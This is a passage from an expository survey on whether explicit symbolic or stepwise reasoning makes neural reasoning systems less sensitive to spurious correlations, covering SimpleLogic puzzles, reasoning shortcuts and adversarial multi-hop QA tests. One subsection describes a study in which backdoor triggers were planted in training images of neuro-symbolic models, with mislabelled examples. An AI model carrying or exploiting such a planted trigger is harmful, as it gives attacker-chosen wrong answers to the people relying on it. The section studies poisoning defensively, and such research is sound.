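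A stricter method checks each step before the system can continue. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a language model writes each step as a triple, and a second, specially trained model compares the triple with the documents. If the documents do not support it, the second model explains the error and the first tries again. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points across 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The improvement depended on having a separate checker. When the language models checked their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%.

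This is close to the test that NLProlog lacks, which is whether a sentence states the relation the proof needs. But the checker is a neural network trained on questions from the same three collections, so it could have learned their spurious correlations. It was also trained on wrong final answers, so part of the gain may come from checking the answer again rather than from better steps. Kwon and colleagues left out the 3% to 14% of validation questions where they could not find a supported chain of facts, so the gain applies to questions with complete evidence.

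NLProlog's training included no such supervision. Datasets such as 2WikiMultiHopQA now list the supporting facts for each question, so researchers could train a prover to prefer proofs that use them. They could also allow two names to match only when they refer to the same thing, which would rule out treating the concert hall as Saint Petersburg. This restriction would force the prover to use a rule whenever an answer needs two facts, which would probably lower accuracy while the rules remain poorly learned.

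## Experiments with planted correlations

Artificial logic puzzles come closer to the ideal test than ablations do. A program generates the puzzles and computes their answers, so experimenters can change a spurious correlation and still know every right answer. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimpleLogic, the set of puzzles used in the most relevant experiments.

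### Puzzles that give away their answers

A SimpleLogic puzzle lists facts and rules about one person and asks whether a further statement follows. A very short one could be:

```
Facts:  Alice is tender. Alice is lonely.
Rules:  If tender, then homely.
        If homely and lonely, then proud.
        If messy, then shiny.
Query:  Is Alice proud?
```

The answer is True, and the proof takes two steps. If the query were "Is Alice shiny?", the answer would be False, because nothing shows that she is messy and anything that cannot be proved counts as false. The real puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and require proofs of at most six steps. The adjectives are only labels, so replacing "tender" with "purple" throughout would not change the answer.

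A program can solve these puzzles by forward chaining. It applies every rule whose conditions are among the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches the query or can't derive anything new.

Puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer True, because adding a rule can create a proof but never destroy one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, the answer is True for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A system could therefore do fairly well by counting rules, even though adding irrelevant rules to a puzzle doesn't change its answer.

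Three ways of sampling the puzzles produce different correlations:

- **Rule-Priority (RP):** the program picks facts, rules and a query at random, then works out the answer.
- **Label-Priority (LP):** the program first decides which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that agree.
- **Balanced RP:** the program discards RP puzzles until about half of those with any given number of rules, up to 80, have the answer True.

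The laws of logic are the same in all three, so a system that applies the rules should do equally well on each.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a neural language model, to label puzzles True or False. After training on RP, it correctly answered 95.5% of six-step RP puzzles but only 57.3% of six-step LP puzzles. After training on a mixture of both, it did almost perfectly on the mixture but scored 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly modified version of LP.

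BERT is large enough to solve these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that one layer read the puzzle and each later layer carried out a round of forward chaining, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. The trained model had fit the data in a different way. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports a similar result for other logic problems, where models learned patterns left by the problem generator instead of the general task.

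Only balanced RP isolates the effect of the rule count. The RP-trained BERT fell from 95.5% on six-step RP puzzles to 88.3% on balanced ones, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole drop to its use of the rule count. However, a BERT trained on balanced puzzles scored 94.4% on them and 97.0% on ordinary RP, so the balanced puzzles are probably a little harder. Subtracting that 2.6-point difference leaves 4.6 of the 7.2 points to attribute to the rule count. The much larger drop on LP must come mostly from other differences, such as further correlations or unfamiliar kinds of proof.

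### Can the correlations be removed from the data?

Zhang and colleagues argue that no one can remove all such correlations. The link between the number of rules and the answer follows from logic, so it will appear in any dataset not built to prevent it. The same is true of the number of facts. The average length of the rules has the opposite effect, since a rule with more conditions is harder to satisfy. Countless other features also correlate with the answer, alone or in combination, and some are too complex for a person to think of.

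Combinations are especially expensive to remove. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer True, where p is more than half. To end up with the same number of these puzzles, half of them False, the program must generate k times as many and discard the surplus:

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

The table shows how the cost rises as features combine. Rule length is the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a one-adjective rule.

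| Feature of the RP puzzle | Answer is True | Puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, rule length about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, rule length about 2.7, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are for single combinations, and other combinations can be more lopsided. Balancing just the rule count, for puzzles with up to 80 rules, required generating 5.6 million puzzles and keeping a tenth of them.

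This argument is about discarding puzzles, which takes more resources than editing them. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, made pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers, for example by removing a rule that the proof needed and adding a harmless one. Adding these pairs to the training data cut the correlation between rule count and answer from 0.277 to 0.019. They acknowledge that more complex correlations remain, so Zhang and colleagues' broader point still holds.

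Vompa and Tammet also found that in RP puzzles, the number of times the queried term occurs has a correlation of 0.431 with the answer, stronger than that of the rule count. This is closer to the 2019 conjecture because it is a query-text correlation, which a system could exploit by looking for the question's word in the text. Their editing reduced the correlation to 0.078.

Neither count can affect a prover that applies the rules exactly. A system in which a neural network chooses the steps is the harder case.

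### Whole proofs and single steps

Enström and colleagues compared three systems on SimpleLogic. The classifier is a BERT model that outputs only True or False. The whole-proof model is based on BART, a language model of similar size that can generate text, and writes a complete proof before its answer. The stepwise system also uses BART, but the network proposes one rule at a time to the symbolic module described earlier. The researchers trained a separate version of each system on each kind of puzzle and tested every version on all three kinds.

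| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier (%) | Whole-proof model (%) | Stepwise system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | LP | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| LP | RP | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| LP | Balanced RP | 72.7 | 81.4 | 99.81 |
| RP | LP | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| RP | RP | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| RP | Balanced RP | 96.4 | 85.5 | 100 |
| Balanced RP | LP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 99.99 |
| Balanced RP | RP | 98.8 | 88.7 | 99.98 |
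| Balanced RP | Balanced RP | 97.9 | 89.9 | 99.99 |

From LP to RP, the classifier's score fell by 23.6 points, the whole-proof model's by 13.3 and the stepwise system's by 0.1. Each test set contains about 28,000 puzzles, so the choice of puzzles cannot explain gaps of this size.

The gap is much smaller when only the correlation between rule count and answer changes. Moving from RP to balanced RP lowered the classifier's score by 2.1 points and did not lower the stepwise system's. Most of the stepwise system's advantage therefore appears when the puzzles change in many ways at once. This is good evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar puzzles, but weaker evidence that it is less sensitive to any particular correlation.

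A model that writes proofs can still learn shortcuts. The whole-proof model lost fewer points than the classifier when the puzzles changed, but it started from a lower score, and its LP-trained version had learned to use depth as a shortcut. Deeper puzzles are more often False, and this model answered False to nearly all of the deepest ones. It scored 76.5% on six-step RP puzzles, about 76% of which are False, but labelled only 3% of the true statements as True.

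The whole-proof model also seems to have used the rule count. Training it on balanced RP instead of RP raised its score on LP by 8 points. About half of this gain may be a general improvement, since its score on ordinary RP also rose by 4.2 points. Earlier, *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020) found that models that answered questions about short stories directly tended to do better than models that had to write a proof, at least when the stories used a simple template.

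The stepwise system gives its network an easier task. At most steps, the network only has to find a rule whose conditions are among the facts, and the total number of rules is of little use in identifying that rule. By the time the network has to answer True or False, the module has already added the derived facts to the puzzle, so the network can check whether the query is among them or whether any applicable rule remains.

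### Was it the symbolic module?

The stepwise system and the whole-proof model differ in more than the symbolic module. Splitting proofs into steps turned a dataset of 840,000 puzzles into almost four million training examples. The whole-proof model learned from proofs that work backward from the query, while the stepwise system learned from steps that work forward from the facts. Enström and colleagues suggest that the whole-proof model may also have struggled with the way they wrote failed proofs. They did not train a model on single steps without the symbolic module, so their experiments do not separate the effect of the steps from that of the module.

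The module checks each proposed rule and updates the puzzle. Checking can explain little of the difference, because the network made an error of any kind in at most 0.89% of proofs on any test set. Even if all those proofs had ended in wrong answers, accuracy would have stayed at about 99%. Updating the puzzle could explain much more, because the network then doesn't have to keep track of what it has derived.

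Later experiments suggest that networks can learn to do this without a symbolic module. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained small networks to decide whether one letter leads to another through rules such as A→B and B→C. In an early version of their data, False puzzles always contained one more distinct letter than True ones. A network trained only on the answers solved the task by counting letters. When a network was also trained to write out the chain of rules, it looked up and connected the rules instead, even though its training data had the same flaw.

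With the flaw removed, the answer-only network memorised its training puzzles and did no better than chance on new ones, even with 150,000 examples. The network that wrote out the steps trained on 3,072 puzzles and solved new ones almost perfectly, although only about a fifth of training runs succeeded within the time allowed.

Vompa and Tammet found a similar benefit on puzzles much closer to those of Enström and colleagues. They trained small networks on RP puzzles and tested them on LP. Teaching a network to write steps as well as answers raised the accuracy of its direct answers, given without writing steps first, by an average of 18.9 points. In networks with enough layers, direct answers were about as accurate as answers after written steps on puzzles of up to six steps, but less accurate on deeper puzzles.

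The edited puzzles also raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 points in networks that had learned the steps. In networks that had learned only the answers, the edited puzzles made no clear difference to accuracy on puzzles of up to six steps. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends entirely on spurious correlations has little to learn from once those correlations are removed.

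Given these results, learning from individual steps probably accounts for much of the stepwise system's success. The symbolic module may also help, but none of these experiments tests this by comparing the same network with and without it.

### The errors that remained

The stepwise system's most common error was to propose a rule that was not in the puzzle. Usually the network had left out one of a rule's conditions or replaced a word with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless". The module rejected these rules, so most of the affected proofs still reached the right answer.

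These errors show that the network itself remained sensitive to the kind of puzzle. After training on LP, it proposed nonexistent rules in 0.036% of proofs on LP and 0.868% on balanced RP, about 24 times as often. The error rate of the final answers rose far less, from 0.02% on LP to 0.19% on balanced RP. This is the clearest sign that the symbolic check made the system less sensitive, although the effect is small because the network made few errors.

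The check does not cover the decision to stop. In a few proofs (at most 0.007% on any test set), the network confused the query with a synonym. For example, when asked whether someone was cute, it derived that the person was adorable and answered True. Every rule in the proof was valid, but together they proved the wrong statement. A module that checked for an exact match between the query and the facts would have caught this.

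NLProlog makes the same kind of match deliberately, through weak unification, because ordinary text often uses words like "cute" and "adorable" interchangeably.

In another rare error, the network treated the conclusion of the last rule as a fact, because the facts follow directly after the rules in the input. Enström and colleagues suggest shuffling the order during training so that position is no longer a useful cue.

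### Triggers planted in images

Experimenters can also plant a correlation by adding a distinctive pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and giving those examples wrong labels. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) did this with neuro-symbolic models in which a neural network recognises what is in an image and a logic program derives the answer.

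In two of the four tasks, the model computes the sum or product of a handwritten digit and a given number. In another, it identifies an item of clothing that must go with a second, known item, and in the last, it identifies which actions a car may take in a traffic scene. None of the tasks involves understanding text. The comparison is unusually well matched, because the model with logic and the purely neural model use the same image network, training data and training settings.

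The image network learned to recognise the trigger in both kinds of model. The logic helped only when the planted answer conflicted with the rules. For instance, the driving model with logic never output "go forward" and "stop" at once, whereas the purely neural model often did. When the planted answer was a legitimate action, such as stopping, the logic gave little or no protection. It also did little on most tasks when any wrong answer counted as a success for the trigger.

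The same could happen with text. If a misleading phrase caused a network to wrongly extract that the concert hall is in Helsinki, a prover could validly conclude that the hall is in Finland. Logical rules would not expose the error because the conclusion breaks none of them. They can also fail to expose concept shortcuts, in which a network learns the wrong meaning for a symbol, even when no one has planted a trigger.

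Planted triggers are a severe test because the model must learn the trigger to fit the wrong labels. An ordinary spurious correlation agrees with the right answer in most training examples, and a model may be able to fit those examples in other ways.

### From templates to ordinary text

SimpleLogic supplies the facts and rules, so it does not test the step where NLProlog is most vulnerable, which is matching prose to the relation a proof needs. Enström and colleagues' results therefore support a narrower claim than the 2019 conjecture: once a system has the right facts and rules, applying them one step at a time can make it much less sensitive to patterns in the puzzles.

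The correlations also differ in kind, since a rule count has nothing to do with the words a question shares with a text. The number of times the queried term occurs is closer to word overlap, but Enström and colleagues did not control it separately. *JustLogic* (2025), a newer set of synthetic deduction problems with the answers True, False and Uncertain, contains a stronger correlation of this type. A simple rule based on word overlap scores 71.8%, and one based only on the form of the question scores 66.4%, while guessing would score about 33%. Human participants did better on the problems where the overlap rule fails, so they were evidently not relying on it. Comparing a prover with a neural network on those problems would test the conjecture more directly than SimpleLogic does.

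The neural models in the 2024 comparison are also far weaker than recent ones. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) tested language models on SimpleLogic-style puzzles of up to 11 steps. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, solved all of them, both with ordinary words and with random strings of characters in place of the adjectives. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 93% with ordinary words to about 65% with random strings. Random strings remove familiar associations, as do the implausible nouns in tests of language models with logic solvers, but they are also harder to read and copy. GPT-5's result shows that a neural model can solve such puzzles without a separate prover, so BERT's failure in 2022 does not mean that neural networks in general can't solve them.

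Researchers can also plant correlations in ordinary text. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adding irrelevant features, such as a date, to a chosen share of training examples. One of its tasks is answering questions from documents. Researchers could use the same method on a prover and a neural network that share a component for extracting facts. They would need to record whether each wrong answer came from a wrongly extracted fact or a wrong inference.

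## Why sound rules can rest on wrongly learned concepts

A system that reads ordinary prose must learn what its symbols stand for, unlike one that solves SimpleLogic puzzles. It usually learns this from correct answers alone, which may not contain enough information to determine what each symbol means. The system can then reach correct answers by applying sound rules without error to symbols whose meanings it has learned wrongly. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that explicit symbolic reasoning generally makes systems less sensitive to spurious correlations.

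The theory covers systems in which a neural network, called the extractor, maps an input such as a picture to symbols, and fixed rules map those symbols to an answer. Researchers usually train these systems on correct answers but not correct symbols, which are expensive to label. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a concept shortcut, which they call a "reasoning shortcut", as an extractor that fits the training answers as well as any extractor could but whose symbols do not match the true ones. One example is the self-driving car that mistook pedestrians for red lights.

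### Every mapping that fits a two-bit puzzle

A small example from the 2025 survey by Marconato and colleagues can be worked out in full. Each picture shows two handwritten bits, and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same (the XOR rule). There are four kinds of picture: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The extractor can read each kind as any of the four, which makes 4⁴, or 256, possible mappings. Suppose the training data include every kind of picture with its correct answer. A mapping fits if it reads 00 and 11 as pairs of equal bits, and 01 and 10 as pairs of different bits. Sixteen mappings do:

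| | 00 read as | 01 read as | 10 read as | 11 read as | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Correct |
| 2 | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Order of bits reversed |
| 3 | 00 | 01 | 01 | 11 | |
| 4 | 00 | 10 | 10 | 11 | |
| 5 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 00 | |
| 6 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | Every bit flipped |
| 7 | 11 | 01 | 01 | 00 | |
| 8 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | |
| 9 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 00 | |
| 10 | 00 | 10 | 01 | 00 | |
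| 11 | 00 | 01 | 01 | 00 | Only the answer survives |
| 12 | 00 | 10 | 10 | 00 | |
| 13 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 11 | |
| 14 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 11 | |
| 15 | 11 | 01 | 01 | 11 | |
| 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | |

Fifteen of the sixteen mappings are concept shortcuts. The rule excludes 240 other mappings, but training on answers gives no basis for choosing among the remaining sixteen. Testing accuracy on new pictures would not help either, because all sixteen give the correct answer for every picture.

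Mapping 11 matters most for the question of spurious correlations. Here the extractor in effect computes the answer itself and encodes it as 01 for "different" and 00 for "same", so the rule only decodes it. Suppose that every training picture with the answer 1, and no others, had a smudge in the corner. An extractor could then fit the training data perfectly by outputting 01 when there was a smudge and 00 otherwise. The system would show a valid derivation for each answer but be just as sensitive to the smudge as a network without rules.

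### What controls the number of shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of mappings that fit. Write g for the true symbols of an input, α(g) for the symbols the extractor assigns, and β for the rules. Then

N = number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

One of these N mappings is correct, and the other N − 1 are concept shortcuts. The number grows quickly. If M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, the extractor can map them among themselves in M^M ways. Two bits give 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, and three bits with a similar rule, based on whether the number of ones is odd, give 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

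N depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. The two-bit puzzle shows the effect of each. The survey gives the counts for the original puzzle and for a single reader that handles one bit at a time. The other counts follow from the formula.

| Factor | Change to the puzzle | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original puzzle | 16 |
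| Data | No training pictures of 11 | 32 |
| Rules | Answer is the sum of the bits | 4 |
| Rules | Answer is twice the first bit plus the second | 1 |
| Objective | Symbols must also allow a second network to redraw the picture | 4 |
| Objective | Correct symbols supplied for pictures of 00 | 8 |
| Architecture | One reader handles each bit separately | 2 |
| Architecture and rules | One reader for each bit, and the answer is the sum | 1 |

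A model that reads one bit at a time can't work out the answer first, because neither bit alone determines it. The only remaining shortcut is to flip every bit, reading each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0. That shortcut fails too if the task is to add the bits instead of comparing them, because two zeros and two ones then have different sums.

The survey also gives conditions under which a model can learn only the correct mapping. The input must determine the true symbols, and the symbols must determine one answer. The reasoner must also be less confident when it mixes two readings with different answers than when it uses only the better one. If N is 1 under these conditions, any model that fits the answers perfectly, given unlimited data, has learned the right symbols. Without the condition on confidence, a model could still fit the answers by mixing readings.

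The survey explains a theorem by Wang and colleagues (2023) for limited data. It applies when the same reader handles k separate items and the rules give a different answer for each symbol repeated k times. As the error rate for answers approaches zero, the error rate for symbols is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error rate. With two items, a 1% error rate for answers therefore allows an error rate for symbols of up to a constant times 10%. XOR fails the requirement because 00 and 11 have the same answer.

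*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two symbol values turns one mapping that fits the answers into another that also fits, the answers can't determine which is right. Flipping every bit is such a swap. Rules with no such symmetry can still allow shortcuts. Mapping 11, for instance, gives different pictures the same value instead of swapping their values. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) investigates when symmetries account for all the alternative mappings.

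### A relation that changes its meaning

Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that concept shortcuts affect neural theorem provers, the kind of system NLProlog builds on, but they do not work through an example with text. The following example is inferred from their theory and is not a published result.

Suppose a system answers questions about countries with the rule used for the concert hall, which goes from a building to its city and then to the city's country. Each city's country is given, so the network only has to decide which sentences express `located_in`. Each document set has one sentence that names the building's city and one that mentions another city for a different reason, such as a concert tour. In the training questions, both cities happen to be in the same country.

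| Sentences treated as `located_in` | Training: Saint Petersburg and Moscow | New question: Saint Petersburg and Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Location sentences only (correct) | Russia | Russia |
| Both kinds | Russia | Russia and Finland |
| Other mentions only | Russia | Finland |
| Neither | No answer | No answer |

Three of the four possible meanings fit the training answers. In the second row, `located_in` has come to mean "mentioned with". The rule is still sound and every derivation looks reasonable, but the system now relies on a correlation between the query and the text, namely that the places mentioned with a building tend to be in its country. Training questions that pair cities from different countries would expose both wrong meanings.

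Real documents would include some of those questions, so "mentioned with" would rarely fit the training data perfectly. It would then fall outside the formal definition of a concept shortcut, and the training data would provide some signal to correct it. The strength of that signal depends on how often the two meanings lead to different answers. If they differ on only one question in a hundred, a system can score 99% with the wrong meaning.

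Two parts of NLProlog's design should reduce the danger. It blanks out names, so its network can't favour a sentence just for naming Russia. It also needs a proof to reach an answer, so it would have no answer if it detected nothing. By contrast, systems that use rules only as constraints can satisfy them trivially, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes. For example, a network never violates "if p then q" if it never detects p.

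Entity matching and learned rules should make the problem worse. A system that learns its rules as well as its symbols can acquire what the survey calls joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the symbols, the rules or both are wrong. These can far outnumber the shortcuts that exist when the rules are fixed. Suppose a system must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and training never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. If it represents odd as 1 and even as 0, it can learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1 instead of 1. Correct labels for the symbols would not prevent this, because the error is in the rule.

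Marconato and colleagues suggest that word matching in multi-hop questions may be a related failure, in which a system has the right symbols but the wrong rule. They say that making this connection precise is an open problem.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Experiments show that concept shortcuts occur in practice, at least in artificial tasks. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues tested three systems: DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the symbols; Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network during training for breaking the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which treat truth as a matter of degree. They trained each system until they had 30 models that fit the answers almost perfectly. On the three-bit puzzle, which supplied the bits directly instead of pictures, all 90 models had learned a shortcut. On adding two handwritten digits,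 between 83% and 100% of the models had learned one, although the training set contained every pair of digits. No models learned a shortcut on either task when the network handled each bit or digit separately.

Separate reading was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the systems again learned to add two digits, but training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The systems could therefore swap the meanings of even and odd digits without changing the sums. Semantic Loss had an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums but only 0.2% on the digits. The table gives the F1 scores for digits under several remedies. Its last row comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), in which the versions without a remedy scored 4% to 5%.

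| Remedy | DeepProbLog (%) | Semantic Loss (%) | Logic Tensor Networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing the picture from the symbols | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Encouraging use of all ten digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| Prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

A prototype is the average embedding of a few labelled examples of a concept. For each concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's extractor gives a new picture a probability proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the picture's embedding and the concept's prototype. A picture of a 4 therefore has to resemble the labelled 4 as well as give the right sum. The extractor reached the scores in the table with one labelled image per digit. Ordinary extractors that first trained on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached only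 39% to 55% with these three systems, so the labels alone do not explain the gain.

On a second task, with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 25% to 94%. The ordinary extractor with extra training did nearly as well, at 91%. The method depends on having examples of every concept. The score fell to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none. On real driving scenes the improvement was much smaller, from 8% to 16%, even with 126 labelled images. The theory behind the method assumes that examples of different concepts form separate clusters, which is easier with digits than with traffic.

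Training on two tasks at once can also work very well. Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on only a few pairs of digits. Systems that learned only the sum scored 0% on recognizing the digits, and those that learned only the product scored 38% to 78%. Systems that learned both scored 98% to nearly 100%, because few wrong readings of the digits give both the right sum and the right product.

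All these tests except the three-bit puzzle used images, so the remedies' effect on text is unknown. Some remedies have obvious counterparts for text. Researchers could label a few sentences that state each relation and use them as prototypes. But a sentence embedding that mainly reflects topic might place "is a venue in" close to "hosted an orchestra from", and prototypes would then do little to separate them. A pre-trained language model may already distinguish the two phrases, but Marconato and colleagues caution in their survey that large pre-trained models still misidentify some basic visual concepts. Training one sentence reader on several relations would correspond to learning sums and products together, but NLProlog trained a separate model for each relation.

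The survey also describes a way to look for shortcuts without labelling any symbols, which is to train several models to high accuracy and compare their symbols. If the symbols differ, the answers did not determine their meanings, but agreement does not prove that the meanings are right. For a text prover, this would mean checking whether separately trained models use the same sentences as evidence for `located_in`.

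### Errors that build up over several steps

Even if a system has learned the right meanings, it will sometimes misread a sentence, and a longer proof gives it more chances to do so. Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019) analyse this problem using two graphs in *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*. The meaning graph contains n concepts and all the true links between them. The system sees only a linguistic graph, in which each concept appears as λ words or phrases, some true links are missing, and some false ones are present. The system also sometimes misjudges whether two phrases mean the same thing, much as a prover does with weak unification.

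The task is to decide whether two concepts are joined by a path of d links or not connected at all. Let q be the probability that two phrases appear linked when their concepts are not, whether through a false link or a wrong match. Khashabi and colleagues prove three results:

- **Few steps, little noise.** If q × B² < 1/(2eλ²n), where B is the largest number of concepts within d links of any concept, then searching for a short path gives the right verdict with at least a certain probability. That guarantee weakens as d grows.
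- **Many steps, more noise.** If q is at least c/(λn) for some constant c > 1, and d is at least on the order of log n, path search almost surely finds every pair connected. It therefore can't distinguish true connections from false ones.
- **Many steps, slightly more noise still.** If q exceeds c log n/(λn) for a constant c > 0, and d exceeds log n, then for large enough n no algorithm of any kind can reliably tell the two cases apart.

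The noise in the second result is low. With λn phrases in total, c/(λn) amounts to just over one false link per phrase on average. The first result requires far less noise, allowing about one false link for every 1,600 phrases when each concept has three phrases and at most ten concepts are within reach. The three results leave a wide range of conditions between them uncovered.

The guarantee also weakens as errors accumulate over more steps. Suppose there are three phrases per concept, the text preserves 60% of the true links, and the system fails to match two phrases for the same concept 1% of the time. Khashabi and colleagues' formula then gives a guaranteed accuracy of about 88% for two steps and 78% for five, before subtracting anything for false links. Actual accuracy could be higher.

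They also ran a simulation with 2,855 entities from a film database, using three phrases for each. Once the probability of a false link reached about 0.0001, a short path connected almost every pair of phrases, as the second result predicts.

The third result applies to both neural and symbolic systems, so explicit rules cannot recover information that the noise has removed. However, log n is about 8 for a graph the size of the film database, and most multi-hop questions need only two or three links. GPT-5's success on 11-step logic puzzles doesn't conflict with the result, because those puzzles state every fact without noise. The theoretical model also leaves out link types, which a prover can use to reject irrelevant links. It assumes that false links occur independently, but a network that has learned "mentioned with" for `located_in` would make the same mistake whenever a similar sentence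 appeared.

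## Multi-hop tests that alter or remove the evidence

Researchers have less control over questions about Wikipedia text than over logic puzzles, but they can still change the documents and check whether the answer changes. They can add a document in which a shortcut leads to a wrong answer, leaving the real evidence in place, or delete a fact that the intended derivation needs. A system that derives its answers from the evidence should give the same answer after the addition but not after the deletion.

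### Fake documents that reward word matching

Jiang and Bansal's additions to HotpotQA directly target correlations between query and text. One of their examples is a question about where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. One document says he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and another says that company's headquarters are in Mumbai. No other document mentions headquarters, so a system can find the answer just by searching for the word "headquarters".

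To block this shortcut, a program copies the document about the company, changes Mumbai to Delhi and replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, "Valencia Street Circuit". Word matching now leads to both cities, but only Mumbai is connected to Warrier. Jiang and Bansal added four such fake documents for each supporting document that contained the answer. They inspected 50 altered questions and found none in which a fake made the original answer wrong.

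They tested a one-step baseline and a two-step model, both entirely neural. The two-step model can focus on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" in its first step and on the IFFHS vote in its second, and it is also trained to find the entity that links the two documents. The table gives exact-match scores. "Evidence marked" means the model was also trained to mark the sentences that support the answer.

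| Model | Ordinary training: original test | Ordinary training: with fakes | Training with fakes: original test | Training with fakes: with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One step, evidence marked | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two steps | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two steps, evidence marked | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The baseline's drop is good evidence of word matching. When the baseline failed a question it had previously answered correctly, its new answer included text from a fake document 96.3% of the time.

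With ordinary training, the two-step model lost 13.0 points and the baseline lost 15.7. Training with marked evidence cut the baseline's loss to 9.1 points, a larger improvement than adding a second step. With the same training, the two-step model lost 14.1 points and scored below the baseline. These results fit the earlier finding that training on reasoning steps can weaken a shortcut, but they provide little evidence that a multi-step design does so by itself.

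Training on fake documents had the largest effect. After it, both models with marked evidence lost less than half a point, perhaps partly because they had learned to recognise this kind of fake. Doubling the number of fakes lowered the four models' scores by a further 1.2 to 3.5 points.

### Writing out the sub-questions

*Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) describes ModularQA, a system that makes its reasoning steps explicit. A language model writes one sub-question at a time, and the system sends each to a neural reader or a symbolic calculator. For a question about how many days separated the Sendling Christmas Day Massacre from the Battle of Aidenbach, the reader supplied the two dates, 25 December 1705 and 8 January 1706, and the calculator subtracted them to get 14.

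This design could plausibly protect against word matching. For the Schmeichel question, the second sub-question would ask what the IFFHS voted Peter Schmeichel to be in 1992. His name appears in the right document but not in a fake one, so even a reader model that only matched words could use the name to pick the right document. This protection depends on answering the first sub-question correctly.

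Khot and colleagues tested this on a contrast set for DROP rather than on Jiang and Bansal's documents. Experts had built the set by making small changes to existing test examples. These changes usually alter the right answer, so they test whether a system responds to the evidence. ModularQA could handle 239 of the set's 947 questions. Khot and colleagues compared it with NumNet+V2, a neural model designed for DROP.

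| F1 score | Ordinary DROP questions | Contrast set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModularQA | 87.9 | 63.3 | 24.6 |
| NumNet+V2 | 91.6 | 56.2 | 35.4 |

ModularQA was less accurate on ordinary questions but more accurate on the altered ones. Both systems learned from the same DROP questions and from SQuAD, a collection of single-passage questions, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the 239 questions are those that suit ModularQA's reader and calculator, and many need arithmetic that the calculator performs exactly, so the advantage could come from better arithmetic rather than less reliance on shared words.

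On ordinary HotpotQA questions, ModularQA scored 61.8, while Quark, a neural model, scored 75.5. Khot and colleagues suggest that Quark is more likely to exploit regularities in the dataset. That is possible, but 65% of ModularQA's errors on these questions came from sub-questions with several answers or a yes-or-no answer, which its components could not handle.

*MuSiQue* (2021), which introduced the dataset of the same name, compares more closely matched systems. Some neural readers answer a whole question at once, while similar ones answer its sub-questions in order. On MuSiQue, the stepwise version of one reader scored 45.6, against 42.3 for the whole-question version. With a stronger reader, the scores were 49.8 and 47.3. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, going step by step raised the first reader's score from 72.9 to 79.8 but lowered the stronger reader's from 79.5 to 71.2. Explicit steps therefore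 did not reliably improve accuracy even with similar readers, though these scores do not measure sensitivity to spurious correlations.

### Proofs for fact checking

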